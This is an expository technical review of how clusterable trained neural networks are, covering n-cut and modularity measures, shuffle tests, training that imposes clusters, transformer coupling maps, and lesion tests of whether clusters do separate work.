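The eigenvectors solve a relaxed version of the original problem. The relaxed version can assign each neuron any real number, rather than having to put it either in a cluster or outside it, and linear algebra can solve it quickly. In the example, the second eigenvector assigns 1 to every neuron in one cluster and −1 to every neuron in the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.22, the same as the n-cut.

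Real networks are less tidy, and according to the tutorial, the relaxed solution isn't guaranteed to be good. Some ladder-shaped graphs, for example, can be divided evenly by cutting two edges, but a closely related spectral method cuts them lengthwise, through more edges the longer the ladder is. A measured n-cut is therefore only an upper bound on the lowest possible one, and a high value may mean that the algorithm missed the clusters. The result also depends on where k-means starts. Filan and colleagues used the best of ten random starts for most networks and the best of 100 for the largest, whose clusters were less stable.

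### The shuffle test

Filan and colleagues use the term "absolute clusterability" to mean how low a network's n-cut is. A low n-cut can mislead on its own, because any unevenness in the weights gives some divisions a lower n-cut than others. Pruning, for example, lowers the n-cut even if the surviving weights are in random places.

They therefore also measure relative clusterability. They shuffle the weights within each layer, which keeps the same weights but moves them to different pairs of neurons. They then cluster the shuffled copy from scratch, compute its n-cut, and repeat this 50 times, or 100 times for the largest networks. This gives a p-value and the number of standard deviations between the network's n-cut and the average of the shuffled copies. With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02, which a network reaches only if its n-cut is lower than every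 copy's.

The small network above has eight weights of 2 and eight of 0.25, which one can arrange in 12,870 ways. Only 18 of these arrangements, or about one in 700, produce two clusters as clean as the original ones. A fair comparison requires clustering each shuffled copy from scratch. If one kept the original clusters, about half the weight would cross between them after a typical shuffle, and the n-cut would be around 1 even if the shuffled network had good clusters of its own.

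A low p-value is evidence that the weights are not randomly arranged, but it doesn't mean that the clusters are well separated. If the shuffled copies all have nearly the same n-cut, a network's n-cut can be many standard deviations below their mean even though almost as much of its weight crosses between clusters as in the copies.

### Converting n-cut to Q

The SAT studies report modularity (Q), so comparing networks with formulas requires a conversion. As in the previous section, Q for k clusters of equal volume is the share of weight inside them minus 1/k. The share that crosses between them is n-cut/k, so

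Q = 1 − n-cut/k − 1/k

In the example, Q is 1 − 0.11 − 0.5 = 0.39. With the 12 clusters that Filan and colleagues normally use, an n-cut of 11 corresponds to a Q of zero, and a Q of 0.8, which is typical of industrial formulas, would require an n-cut of 1.4.

The conversion fails when the clusters have very different volumes, because n-cut weights clusters equally while Q weights them by volume. Suppose one cluster has 99% of the volume, the other has 1%, and no edge joins them. The n-cut is zero, so the conversion gives a Q of 0.5, but the true value is 1 − 0.99² − 0.01² ≈ 0.02.

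Even with equal volumes, the conversion gives the Q of only one division of the network. In the SAT studies, a formula's Q is the highest value found with any number of communities, so a network's highest Q may be greater than the converted figure.

### What can distort the score

A single tiny detached cluster does occur in practice. Filan and colleagues occasionally found n-cuts near zero in networks trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights. Small groups of neurons had become practically disconnected from the rest, so the low n-cuts were poor evidence about the bulk of the network. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This avoids the false result, but they then selected the sample using the score they were measuring. Reporting the volume of each cluster would expose the problem without discarding any networks.

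The result also depends on the number of clusters. Filan and colleagues trained 40 pruned networks on small images of handwritten digits and clothes, and compared each with 320 shuffled copies. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, between 37 and 40 of the networks had a lower n-cut than all their copies. With two clusters, none did, and the n-cuts were about 0.32 with or without shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

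They don't explain the failure at two clusters, but the layered structure is a plausible reason. The two-way division with the lowest n-cut may be the one that separates the early layers from the late ones, since it cuts the weights at only one depth. In a network with five weight matrices of equal total weight, cutting through the middle one gives an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Shuffling within layers doesn't change these totals, so the same cut has the same n-cut in the shuffled copies. Such a division also wouldn't be evidence of independent parts, because the late layers get all their input from the early ones.

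The weights of a ReLU network are partly arbitrary, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the function the network computes. For example, if a neuron has one incoming edge of weight 1 from its own cluster and one outgoing edge of weight 1 to another cluster, half of its total edge weight is between clusters. With c = 10, the weights become 10 and 0.1, and only about 1% of the total is between clusters. The neuron is still active on the same inputs, so a verifier has to handle the same number of unstable neurons.

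When Filan and colleagues train networks specifically to be clusterable, they rescale every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias have a fixed overall size. Without this correction, training could lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons alone. They don't describe doing the same for networks trained in the ordinary way, so differences in scale may affect those networks' scores.

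Leaving out the biases matters more for verification than for describing the network's wiring. In the two-neuron example from the first section, neuron x₃ was always on over the small input set because its bias was 1. With a bias of 0 it would be unstable, but the graph would be the same.

Discarding the signs of the weights can exaggerate how much two clusters interact. If two neurons in one cluster always have the same output, and a neuron in another cluster receives those outputs with weights of 1 and −1, their effects cancel. The graph still has edges with a total weight of 2 between the clusters.

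Shuffling also changes more than the network's clusters. It preserves the set of weights in each layer but not the degree of every node, which the chance term in Q does preserve. If training concentrates the weight on a few neurons, shuffling spreads it out, which could raise or lower the n-cut. A stricter comparison keeps the zero weights in place and shuffles only the nonzero ones. When Filan and colleagues tried this on some pruned networks, the trained networks were more clusterable than the partly shuffled copies, which were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones. Both the choice of which weights to remove and the arrangement of the remaining ones therefore contributed to clusterability.

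### Clustering by what neurons do

The main alternative is to cluster neurons by their behaviour. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) records every neuron's value before the ReLU on a set of images, then weights the edge between two neurons by their squared rank correlation. This graph can join any two neurons, including two in the same layer. It also captures dependence that comes from shared inputs, which the graph of weights can miss. However, the correlations describe only the sampled images, not every allowed input.

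A graph of weights also has no edges within a layer, which makes it awkward to group the neurons of one layer. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, use a threshold to reduce each weight to present or absent, then group neurons that have similar connections to the layers before and after. To calculate Q, they build a new graph in which the weight of the edge between two neurons is the number of neighbours they share. They tested the method on data from three small networks with extra bundles of connections between them. It separated the networks almost perfectly with up to seven extra bundles, but not with eight or more.

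*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) groups hidden neurons into a tree with every possible number of clusters, so the number doesn't have to be fixed in advance. The method describes each hidden neuron by its signed correlations with every input and output, then repeatedly merges the most similar groups until only one remains. Two neurons also count as having the same role if all their signs are opposite. Watanabe acknowledges that there is no objective way to tell which clustering criterion represents the network best.

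Combining inputs and outputs in one description may also hide a disagreement between them, because two neurons can respond to the same feature of an image but affect different outputs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared grouping neurons by their inputs with grouping them by their effects in 249 small networks trained to recognise digits. Their upstream measures score two neurons as similar if their values vary together across images, or if they are sensitive to the same changes in the input. The downstream measures use the neurons' effects on the output, or on the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. For each measure, they looked for the clusters within a layer that gave the highest Q.

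The upstream measures mostly produced clusters similar to one another, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones. The same difference appeared in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. A high Q for one kind of similarity is therefore weak evidence about the other.

One of the downstream measures comes fairly close to what a verifier needs. It is the second derivative of the loss with respect to two neurons' values, averaged over the test images, and it measures how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's value. Even an average of zero would not establish that the neurons are independent, because the derivative covers only tiny changes around particular images, and positive and negative interactions can cancel in the average.

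Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, raised Q considerably. The number of clusters barely changed, but neurons within a cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps because one could then replace another that was switched off. They note that this has little to do with the ordinary idea of a module, and they question whether the chance term in Q, which comes from the study of random connections, is the right baseline for similarity between neurons.

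### Networks with a residual stream

The main components of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are small layered networks. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, each component reads from a shared channel called the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so any component can influence any later one. A transformer's graph therefore has potential edges from each component to all later ones, not just to those in the next layer. The researcher has to decide whether the graph's nodes are whole components or individual neurons.

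If the nodes are neurons, no single weight connects two neurons in different blocks. The nearest equivalent is the sum of the products of the weights with which one neuron writes to the stream and the weights with which the other reads from it. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) applies a similar idea to a transformer-like model, using products of its weight matrices to build a graph of 8,192 neurons. The analysis kept only entries above a threshold, which left 46,820 of about 67 million possible edges. The positive modularity it found may therefore be little evidence about the many weaker connections, which a verifier can't ignore. Products of fixed weights also leave out attention, because how strongly one position affects another depends on the text.

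*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) instead clusters the coordinates of the residual stream. It records their values on 1,000 text samples, keeps 20 signed correlations for each coordinate, and looks for communities separately at each depth. But in many transformers, one can rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the surrounding matrices without changing what the network computes. Such a rotation may break up clusters of individual coordinates, though it leaves the products of writing and reading weights unchanged.

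## How clusterable trained networks turn out to be

Trained networks are often more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights. But the difference is usually small and depends heavily on the training method. In most cases, more than half of the weight still crosses between clusters. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that Filan and colleagues trained or downloaded in 2021. Special training methods can make small networks much more clustered. The few measurements on language models don't yet show stronger clusters than chance would produce.

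An n-cut is easier to judge when converted to the share of weight that crosses between clusters. With 12 clusters of equal volume, an n-cut of 11 means that 92% of the weight crosses, as it would in a random division. An n-cut of 8 means 67%, and an n-cut of 5 means 42%. The corresponding values of Q are 0, 0.25 and 0.5. A fall from 11 to 8 is therefore a real change in the wiring, but two thirds of the weight still crosses between clusters.

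### Small image networks

Filan and colleagues trained three kinds of network. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) are fully connected, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The small convolutional networks (CNNs) have three convolutional layers of 64 channels each. The largest networks are versions of VGG-16, a deep convolutional design. The MLPs and small CNNs learned to classify either MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of images of clothes. The VGG networks learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

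Filan and colleagues measured five networks for each training condition, before and after pruning away 90% of the weights. The table gives average n-cuts for some of the conditions. "Plain" means training without dropout or a penalty on the weights. L2 penalizes the squares of the weights. L1 penalizes their absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. The last column gives the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies.

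| Network | Training | Pruned | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Below all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Plain | No | 10.02 | 10.17 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 ± 0.11 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Plain | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | L2 | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 ± 0.08 | 3 of 5 |
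| MLP, MNIST | L1 | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Plain | No | 10.69 | 10.67 ± 0.02 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2 | No | 8.05 | 10.25 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L2 | Yes | 10.75 | 9.76 ± 0.06 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Dropout | Yes | 10.27 | 10.07 ± 0.04 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Plain | No | 8.19 | 3.82 ± 0.24 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | No | 8.84 | 8.28 ± 0.12 | 0 of 5 |
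| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | Yes | 6.34 | 7.98 ± 0.21 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and L2 | Yes | 6.14 | 7.99 ± 0.18 | 4 of 5 |

The MLPs give the most consistent results. Each of the 40 networks trained without L1 or L2 had a lower n-cut than all of its copies, on both datasets, with or without dropout and pruning. Pruning lowered the n-cut of both the networks and their copies, while dropout widened the gap between them. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the precursor of the paper by Filan and colleagues, notes that one might expect dropout to have the opposite effect, because it discourages a neuron from relying on only a few others. Lange and colleagues found that dropout makes neurons in the same cluster nearly identical, which may explain the wider gap.

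The pattern doesn't hold for the small CNNs. None of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its copies, under any training condition. L2 regularization had a very large effect before pruning, but after pruning the same networks were less clusterable than their copies. Among the VGG networks, nine of the ten trained with both dropout and pruning passed the test, and only one of the other 40 did. Dropout is standard practice, as Filan and colleagues point out, but pruning is not.

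The strangest result was for pruned MLPs trained with L1, which had an average n-cut of about 10, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.7. A plausible explanation is that L1 leaves a few large weights, which training arranges into connected paths from input to output. Shuffling scatters these weights, and many may end up in small fragments barely connected to the rest, which gives a very low n-cut. The plain VGG networks show a similar gap. In such cases the comparison reflects the effect of shuffling uneven weights more than whether the trained network has clusters.

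The precursor also includes MLPs trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Of the ten trained without dropout, only one had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. Of the ten trained with dropout, nine had a lower n-cut than all of their copies. These MLPs classified only about 42% of new photographs correctly, so they may not be representative of networks that do the task well.

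### Significance and size

Filan and colleagues divided pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout into ten clusters and found an average n-cut of 6.69, against 7.42 ± 0.03 for the copies, a difference of more than 20 standard deviations. Training moved about seven percentage points of the edge weight inside clusters, but 67% still leaves its cluster, compared with 74% in the copies.

Despite its title, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", though less so than untrained networks or shuffled copies. This is also a fair reading of the later measurements on MLPs.

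Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These networks are closer to those in practical use, and all six passed the shuffle test with 100 shuffled copies of each. The last two columns assume that the clusters have equal volume.

| Network | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Standard deviations below copies | Weight crossing, network | Weight crossing, copies |
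|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 ± 0.019 | 22 | 65% | 68% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 ± 0.043 | 8 | 61% | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 2 | 66% | 71% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | over 35 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | over 35 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 5 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The two most statistically significant results are among the smallest effects. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 differ from their copies by only about half a percentage point of the weight, but this gap is dozens of standard deviations because the copies hardly differ from one another. ResNet-18 has the largest gap, at five percentage points, but is only about two standard deviations from its copies.

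Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. It was designed with parallel branches, which remain in place when weights are shuffled within a layer. Depth may partly explain the other networks' low n-cuts. A chain of 49 equally heavy weight matrices can be divided into 12 stacks of neighbouring layers by cutting only 11 matrices, so about 22% of the weight runs between stacks, whatever the network has learned. Before training, the small CNNs have an n-cut of about 10.9 and the deeper VGG networks about 8.5, which is consistent with this explanation. Such stacks are not independent parts, and neither are the early and late layers.

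Converting to Q makes the difference between absolute and relative clusterability even plainer. ResNet-50 has a Q of about 0.57 and Inception-V3 about 0.67, but the shuffled copies of each network have about the same Q as the original. Both values count as strong by the usual convention. *Reversing the Lens* (2025), a study of human expertise, notes that under this convention a Q near 0 is no better than random. Zero is the wrong baseline here because a program that searches for the best division will find one with a positive Q even in random weights.

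### Comparison with industrial formulas

The conversion gives a Q of about 0.23 for the pruned MNIST networks with dropout and 0.16 for the copies. Most families of industrial formulas have a Q of around 0.8, while random formulas near the hardest ratio have 0.15 to 0.19, so these networks are much closer in modularity to random formulas than to industrial ones. With ten equal clusters, a Q of 0.8 would mean that only 10% of the weight crosses between clusters, compared with 67% in these networks.

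The comparison is rough because the converted Q assumes clusters of equal volume and comes from a method that minimizes the n-cut for a fixed number of clusters. Using fewer clusters raises Q for the same networks, from about 0.25 with seven clusters to 0.29 with four and 0.33 with two. But the copies reach 0.34 with two clusters, so the division with the highest Q is the one that provides no evidence of learned structure.

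The two kinds of graph also differ in what a line represents, which is a shared constraint in a formula's graph but only one neuron's output feeding into another in a network's. If a network reached a Q of 0.8, it still wouldn't necessarily be as easy to verify as an industrial formula is to solve with a SAT solver. The comparison can only show whether trained networks have a Q similar to that of these formulas, and the MLPs do not.

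### What produces the clusters

Filan and colleagues tested whether clustering is just a by-product of gradient descent. They trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. After pruning, the average n-cut without dropout was 9.34, almost the same as the copies' 9.33. When they trained without pruning for 1,000 epochs instead of 20, the n-cut was no lower than before training.

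The result changed when they reduced the dataset to 3,000 random images, which a network can memorize. The networks without dropout learned every label, and all ten had a lower n-cut than their copies, 8.75 against 9.15 on average. Clustering thus appears along with learning. But these networks were slightly more clustered than the same kind trained on MNIST, and random labels have no natural parts for the clusters to correspond to, so a cluster in the weights need not reflect a division in the task.

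Another set of experiments used tasks that seem suited to such a division. In one, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give their sum modulo 10. A network could reasonably process the two halves in separate groups of neurons and then combine the results. In the control task, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the gap between networks and copies was 0.72 for the sum and 0.11 for the control. With clothes instead of digits, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, and the networks for the sum had a higher n-cut than the control networks. Even in the best case, about 70% of the weight crossed between clusters.

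Filan and colleagues also trained networks both to recognize digits and to count vertical lines. They expected a lower n-cut than for either task alone if different regions specialized in different kinds of input. Without dropout, however, the mixed networks had n-cuts of 8.0 to 8.3, which fell between the 7.4 for lines and the 8.9 for digits. Filan and colleagues caution that the line task is artificial, which makes it hard to generalize from this result.

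### Training clusters in

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, engineers might still train a network to have stronger ones. Imposed clusters would be just as useful for verification, provided that the network still performed its task.

Filan and colleagues first tried adding a training loss penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian. By the extended Cheeger inequality, a low k-th smallest eigenvalue means that the graph divides easily into k parts. Gradient descent can lower an eigenvalue because its derivative with respect to entry (i, j) of a symmetric version of the matrix is uᵢuⱼ, where u is the corresponding unit eigenvector. They applied the penalty to small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels.

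| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Below all copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 ± 0.03 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 ± 0.12 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 ± 0.23 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 ± 0.20 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues write that the penalty makes networks more clusterable in both the absolute and the relative sense, with little loss of accuracy, but their figures only partly support this. Before pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93, but it lowered their copies' n-cut further, from 10.04 to 8.14. The penalized networks were therefore less clusterable than their copies on average. The penalty seems to have mostly made the weights more uneven, which lowers the n-cut of even a random arrangement.

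After pruning, the claim about relative clusterability holds, and the share of weight that crosses between clusters falls to about 46%. But test accuracy is 89.6%, compared with 93.4% for pruned networks without the penalty, so the error rate is more than 50% higher (10.4% versus 6.6%).

Their second method is simpler and worked better on MLPs. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. This raises the share of the weight between hidden layers that connects neurons with the same tag from 10% to about 46%. They then trained the networks as usual.

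The clusters survived in the pruned MNIST networks, which had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 ± 0.04 for their copies. Test accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.4% for pruned networks with ordinary initialization. The converted Q is about 0.44, against 0.15 for the copies, which is by far the largest gap in the study for pruned MLPs classifying images. However, nearly half of the weight still ran between clusters.

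The method had much less effect on convolutional networks, for which Filan and colleagues used a milder version that multiplied the weights by 0.8 and 2.8. The small CNNs passed the shuffle test before pruning, but only by about one percentage point of the weight, and none passed after pruning. No VGG network passed before or after pruning. It isn't clear whether convolutional networks are harder to cluster or the milder version was too weak.

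In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture that ordinary networks are less modular than brains because reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor the most popular penalties. Brains don't have this symmetry. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, produced modular networks for many simple tasks, including symbolic formulas and small algorithmic problems. The tasks are too simple to show what drawbacks modularity would have in a large network.

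### Rewarding separation directly

Other researchers have put the share of weight inside clusters straight into the training loss. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did this with small image networks. Golechha withdrew that paper in July 2025 and directed readers to a substantially changed one with different authors. In the newer paper, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, score each weight matrix separately:

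C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 if no weight crosses between clusters. A random division into k equal clusters gives a C of about 1/k. Training minimizes the usual loss minus λ times C, where λ sets how strongly training favors separation.

They first measured networks trained without this term. Spectral clustering of a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters gave a C of 0.6, where a random division would give 0.5. They describe the clusters as highly enmeshed. The small excess is hard to interpret because they compared it with a random division rather than with a clustering of shuffled weights.

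With the extra term, the clusters separate almost completely. The 2024 paper reports a C of 0.99 for a small MLP on MNIST and a small CNN on CIFAR-10, each with four clusters. The researchers trained each network for one epoch, then chose the clusters by spectral clustering. In the 2025 paper, they instead divided the neurons into equal blocks, usually before any training, because a better starting division brought no lasting gain. The network evidently adapts to whatever division it is given. This makes the method practical, since nobody has to find existing clusters first, but its success is not evidence that ordinary networks contain such clusters.

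The effect on accuracy is less certain than the separation. Both papers state that performance did not fall on the tasks studied, but neither compares the test accuracies of clustered and ordinary image networks. They mention an accuracy above 95% on every CIFAR-10 class. The CNN described in the 2024 paper has a single convolutional layer of 16 channels, while the much larger VGG networks of Filan and colleagues reached only 86% to 91% on new images. The 95% is therefore probably accuracy on the training images, which would not reveal a loss on new ones. Both papers leave the full trade-off between separation and performance to future work, and the earlier one says it will probably be challenging for larger models and harder tasks.

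Golechha and colleagues also report that clustering shrinks circuits. They removed every connection that didn't contribute to recognising a given CIFAR-10 class and counted the remaining parameters. Ordinary networks kept 61% more parameters than clustered ones, on average across the ten classes. On MNIST, the excess ranged from 8% to 68%, depending on the digit. Some reduction is expected, because separating a layer into four equal clusters drives about three quarters of its weights towards zero before any connections are removed.

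They also argue that modular layers produce far fewer linear regions (one for each on/off pattern), because the counts for separate modules add instead of multiplying. This is wrong as a count of regions, because patterns in independent modules can combine freely. The counts add only if a verifier can check each module separately, which also depends on the property it has to prove.

### Language models

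The same loss term works on at least one very small transformer. Golechha and colleagues used it to train a one-layer model on modular addition, and the model solved the task completely with every component fully separated into clusters. This is the clearest example of separation without a loss of performance, though the task has an exact and fairly simple solution.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text. For each layer, they raised C until it stopped improving or the model's performance began to fall. The weight matrices leading into the MLP blocks could usually become more clustered than those leading out, except in the first layer. However, this treats each matrix separately. The attention heads and the residual stream still connect the clusters of one layer to those of the next, so even perfectly separated MLP matrices would not divide the model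 into independent parts.

Golechha and colleagues found that clusters in Pythia-70m, a language model with ordinary training, were about as enmeshed as those in their image networks. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement, using the weights of GPT-2 models, GPT-Neo and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, but the method covers every pair of components in which one can write to the residual stream and the other can read from it later.

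Suppose that the matrix W describes how one component writes to the stream and R how another reads from it. The coupling between them is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This C, which is unrelated to the score used by Golechha and colleagues, lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons, it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction in which one writes and the direction that the other reads. If the directions are random, the average of C² is 1/d, where d is the width of the stream.

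The couplings between attention heads in trained models are far from random. In untrained models, 2% to 3% of pairs of heads were more than two standard deviations above the chance level, and about as many were that far below it. After training, 70% to 89% of pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance in either direction. But strong departures from chance in individual pairs don't by themselves mean that the heads form communities.

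To look for communities in GPT-2 small, Wang kept only exceptionally strong couplings between heads. One head can influence another through the queries, keys or values that the second head forms from the stream. Wang compared each coupling with others of the same type between layers the same distance apart, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. The resulting graph links two heads if at least one connection between them remained, and the link's weight is the number that remained, from 1 to 3.

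One connected component contained 133 of the model's 144 heads, and the Louvain method divided it into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. Q was 0.283 and ranged from 0.264 to 0.285 over ten runs with different random seeds. Each community spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the communities are not stacks of neighbouring layers, which may lower the n-cut of deep image networks.

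Wang tested individual couplings against chance but reports no such test for Q, and 0.283 may be close to what a random graph would give. Sparse random graphs can have a fairly high Q because the community search picks divisions that happen to cross few links. The random formulas in the SAT studies had a Q of 0.49 when each variable had about six neighbours, but less than 0.2 when it had about 25. The heads in Wang's graph have about 11 neighbours on average, so a Q near 0.28 would not be surprising for random links. A proper test would rewire the graph many times while keeping each head's number of links, then search every rewired copy for communities.

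Agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that a network is more clusterable than a random one either. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) ran the Louvain method 100 times on a network of modules from language models and grouped the modules that often ended up together. This keeps one unusual run from determining the result, but the procedure would also return groups for a random network, so even stable communities need to be compared with those found in random networks.

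Larger models may divide less evenly. In Pythia-2.8B, one community held 443 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, including most of the heads responsible for copying earlier text. Even if a verifier could treat this community separately, it would still have to handle a large part of the original problem.

A further difficulty is that a verifier has to bound the combined effect of the weak connections, which a researcher can reasonably drop to draw a readable map. Wang's community graph leaves out all of the neurons and more than 96% of the possible connections between heads. Among neurons in GPT-2 small, only 2,066 of about 623 million pairs had a coupling of 0.5 or more, and most pairs were near the chance level. But a neuron in the last layer can read from 33,792 neurons in earlier layers. If C² for each of these pairs is at its chance value of 1/768, the values sum to 44, while a single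 coupling of 0.5 contributes 0.25.

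## Testing whether clusters do separate work

A group of neurons can form a clear cluster in the weights without doing any particular job. Researchers have used three tests, each stricter than the last, to look for separate jobs. The first removes a cluster and measures the damage, the second searches the network for the weights that perform one subtask, and the third splits the network into parts and checks whether together they reproduce its decisions. Some clusters matter more than random groups of neurons, and different functions often use partly different weights. But only one of the four combinations of model and task given the third test passed it.

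### Why a cluster need not be a functional unit

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system functionally specialized to the extent that a particular function consistently uses only one part of it. Neither the n-cut nor Q is defined in terms of any function, so they can't establish that a network is functionally specialized.

Clusters of neurons can fail to match separate functions partly because neurons may act as little more than wires, as *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) points out. The weights do the computing, so two functions can use the same neurons but different weights. A method that groups neurons would then put both functions in one cluster.

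The opposite can also happen, with two well-separated groups of neurons that both work on everything. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks to find out how much separation it takes to prevent this. Each network had two halves of 100 neurons, with every neuron connected to all the others in its half. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually existed. For this design,

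Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

so Q ranges from 0 with all connections present to almost 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups.

Each half of the network received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The halves only needed to share whether their digits were odd or even, so each half could specialize in its own digit.

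Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They retrained only the final step of each half to name a digit, located the weights most useful for naming each digit, and checked whether a half's activity stayed the same when only the other half's digit changed. For the first measure, a retrained final step could name the digits very well even if all the recurrent weights inside the halves were random, because the neurons' activity still contained most of the image. Béna and Goodman therefore forced the information through a bottleneck of five neurons.

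At a Q of 0.35, 85% of the connections lay inside the halves, yet there was little or no specialization. Two of the measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where about 1% of the connections crossed between the halves. The measure based on useful weights rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4.

Ordinary trained networks are far below this level, as are the ones that Filan and colleagues initialized to be clusterable. Only the networks that Golechha and colleagues trained for separation come close. The exact threshold may not apply to these networks, since Béna and Goodman studied one artificial task and counted connections instead of adding up their weights. But their result is enough to show that we can't infer separate functions from a moderately high Q.

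### Removing a cluster

Neuroscientists use lesion studies to learn from brain damage, and Hod and colleagues adapted the method to image classifiers. They started from an ideal case in which every subtask is necessary, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. Removing a group from such a network should hurt the network's performance, and the neurons in a group should respond to related features. Hod and colleagues call the first property importance and the second coherence.

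The researchers used spectral clustering to divide the small networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks into 32. They then split each cluster by layer and tested the pieces separately, because different layers represent different things. They removed each piece by setting all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, then measured how far accuracy fell on test images. Removing any large group of neurons lowers accuracy somewhat, so they compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

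Each piece's rank among its 19 random groups is converted into a number p between 0 and 1. A low p means that removing the piece did more damage than removing most of the random groups. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p over all the pieces. It is about 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random groups, and it would be about 3.7 if removing each piece did more damage than removing any of its 19 random groups.

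They also calculated an effect measure by averaging 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing a piece and μ is the average damage from removing its random groups. A value of 1.2 corresponds to about 50% more damage than removing a random group causes. The table shows the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. "Class" refers to the gap between the most and least affected image classes, which is large if a piece matters mainly for some classes.

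| Network | Fisher, accuracy | Effect, accuracy | Fisher, class | Effect, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

In all five networks, unusually damaging pieces were more common than chance predicts. The same was true when Hod and colleagues clustered each layer separately or used correlations between neurons instead of weights. But the typical piece did more damage than a random group in only two of the five. The Fisher statistic gives extra influence to the pieces with the lowest p-values, so it can be high when a few pieces are very important and most are not.

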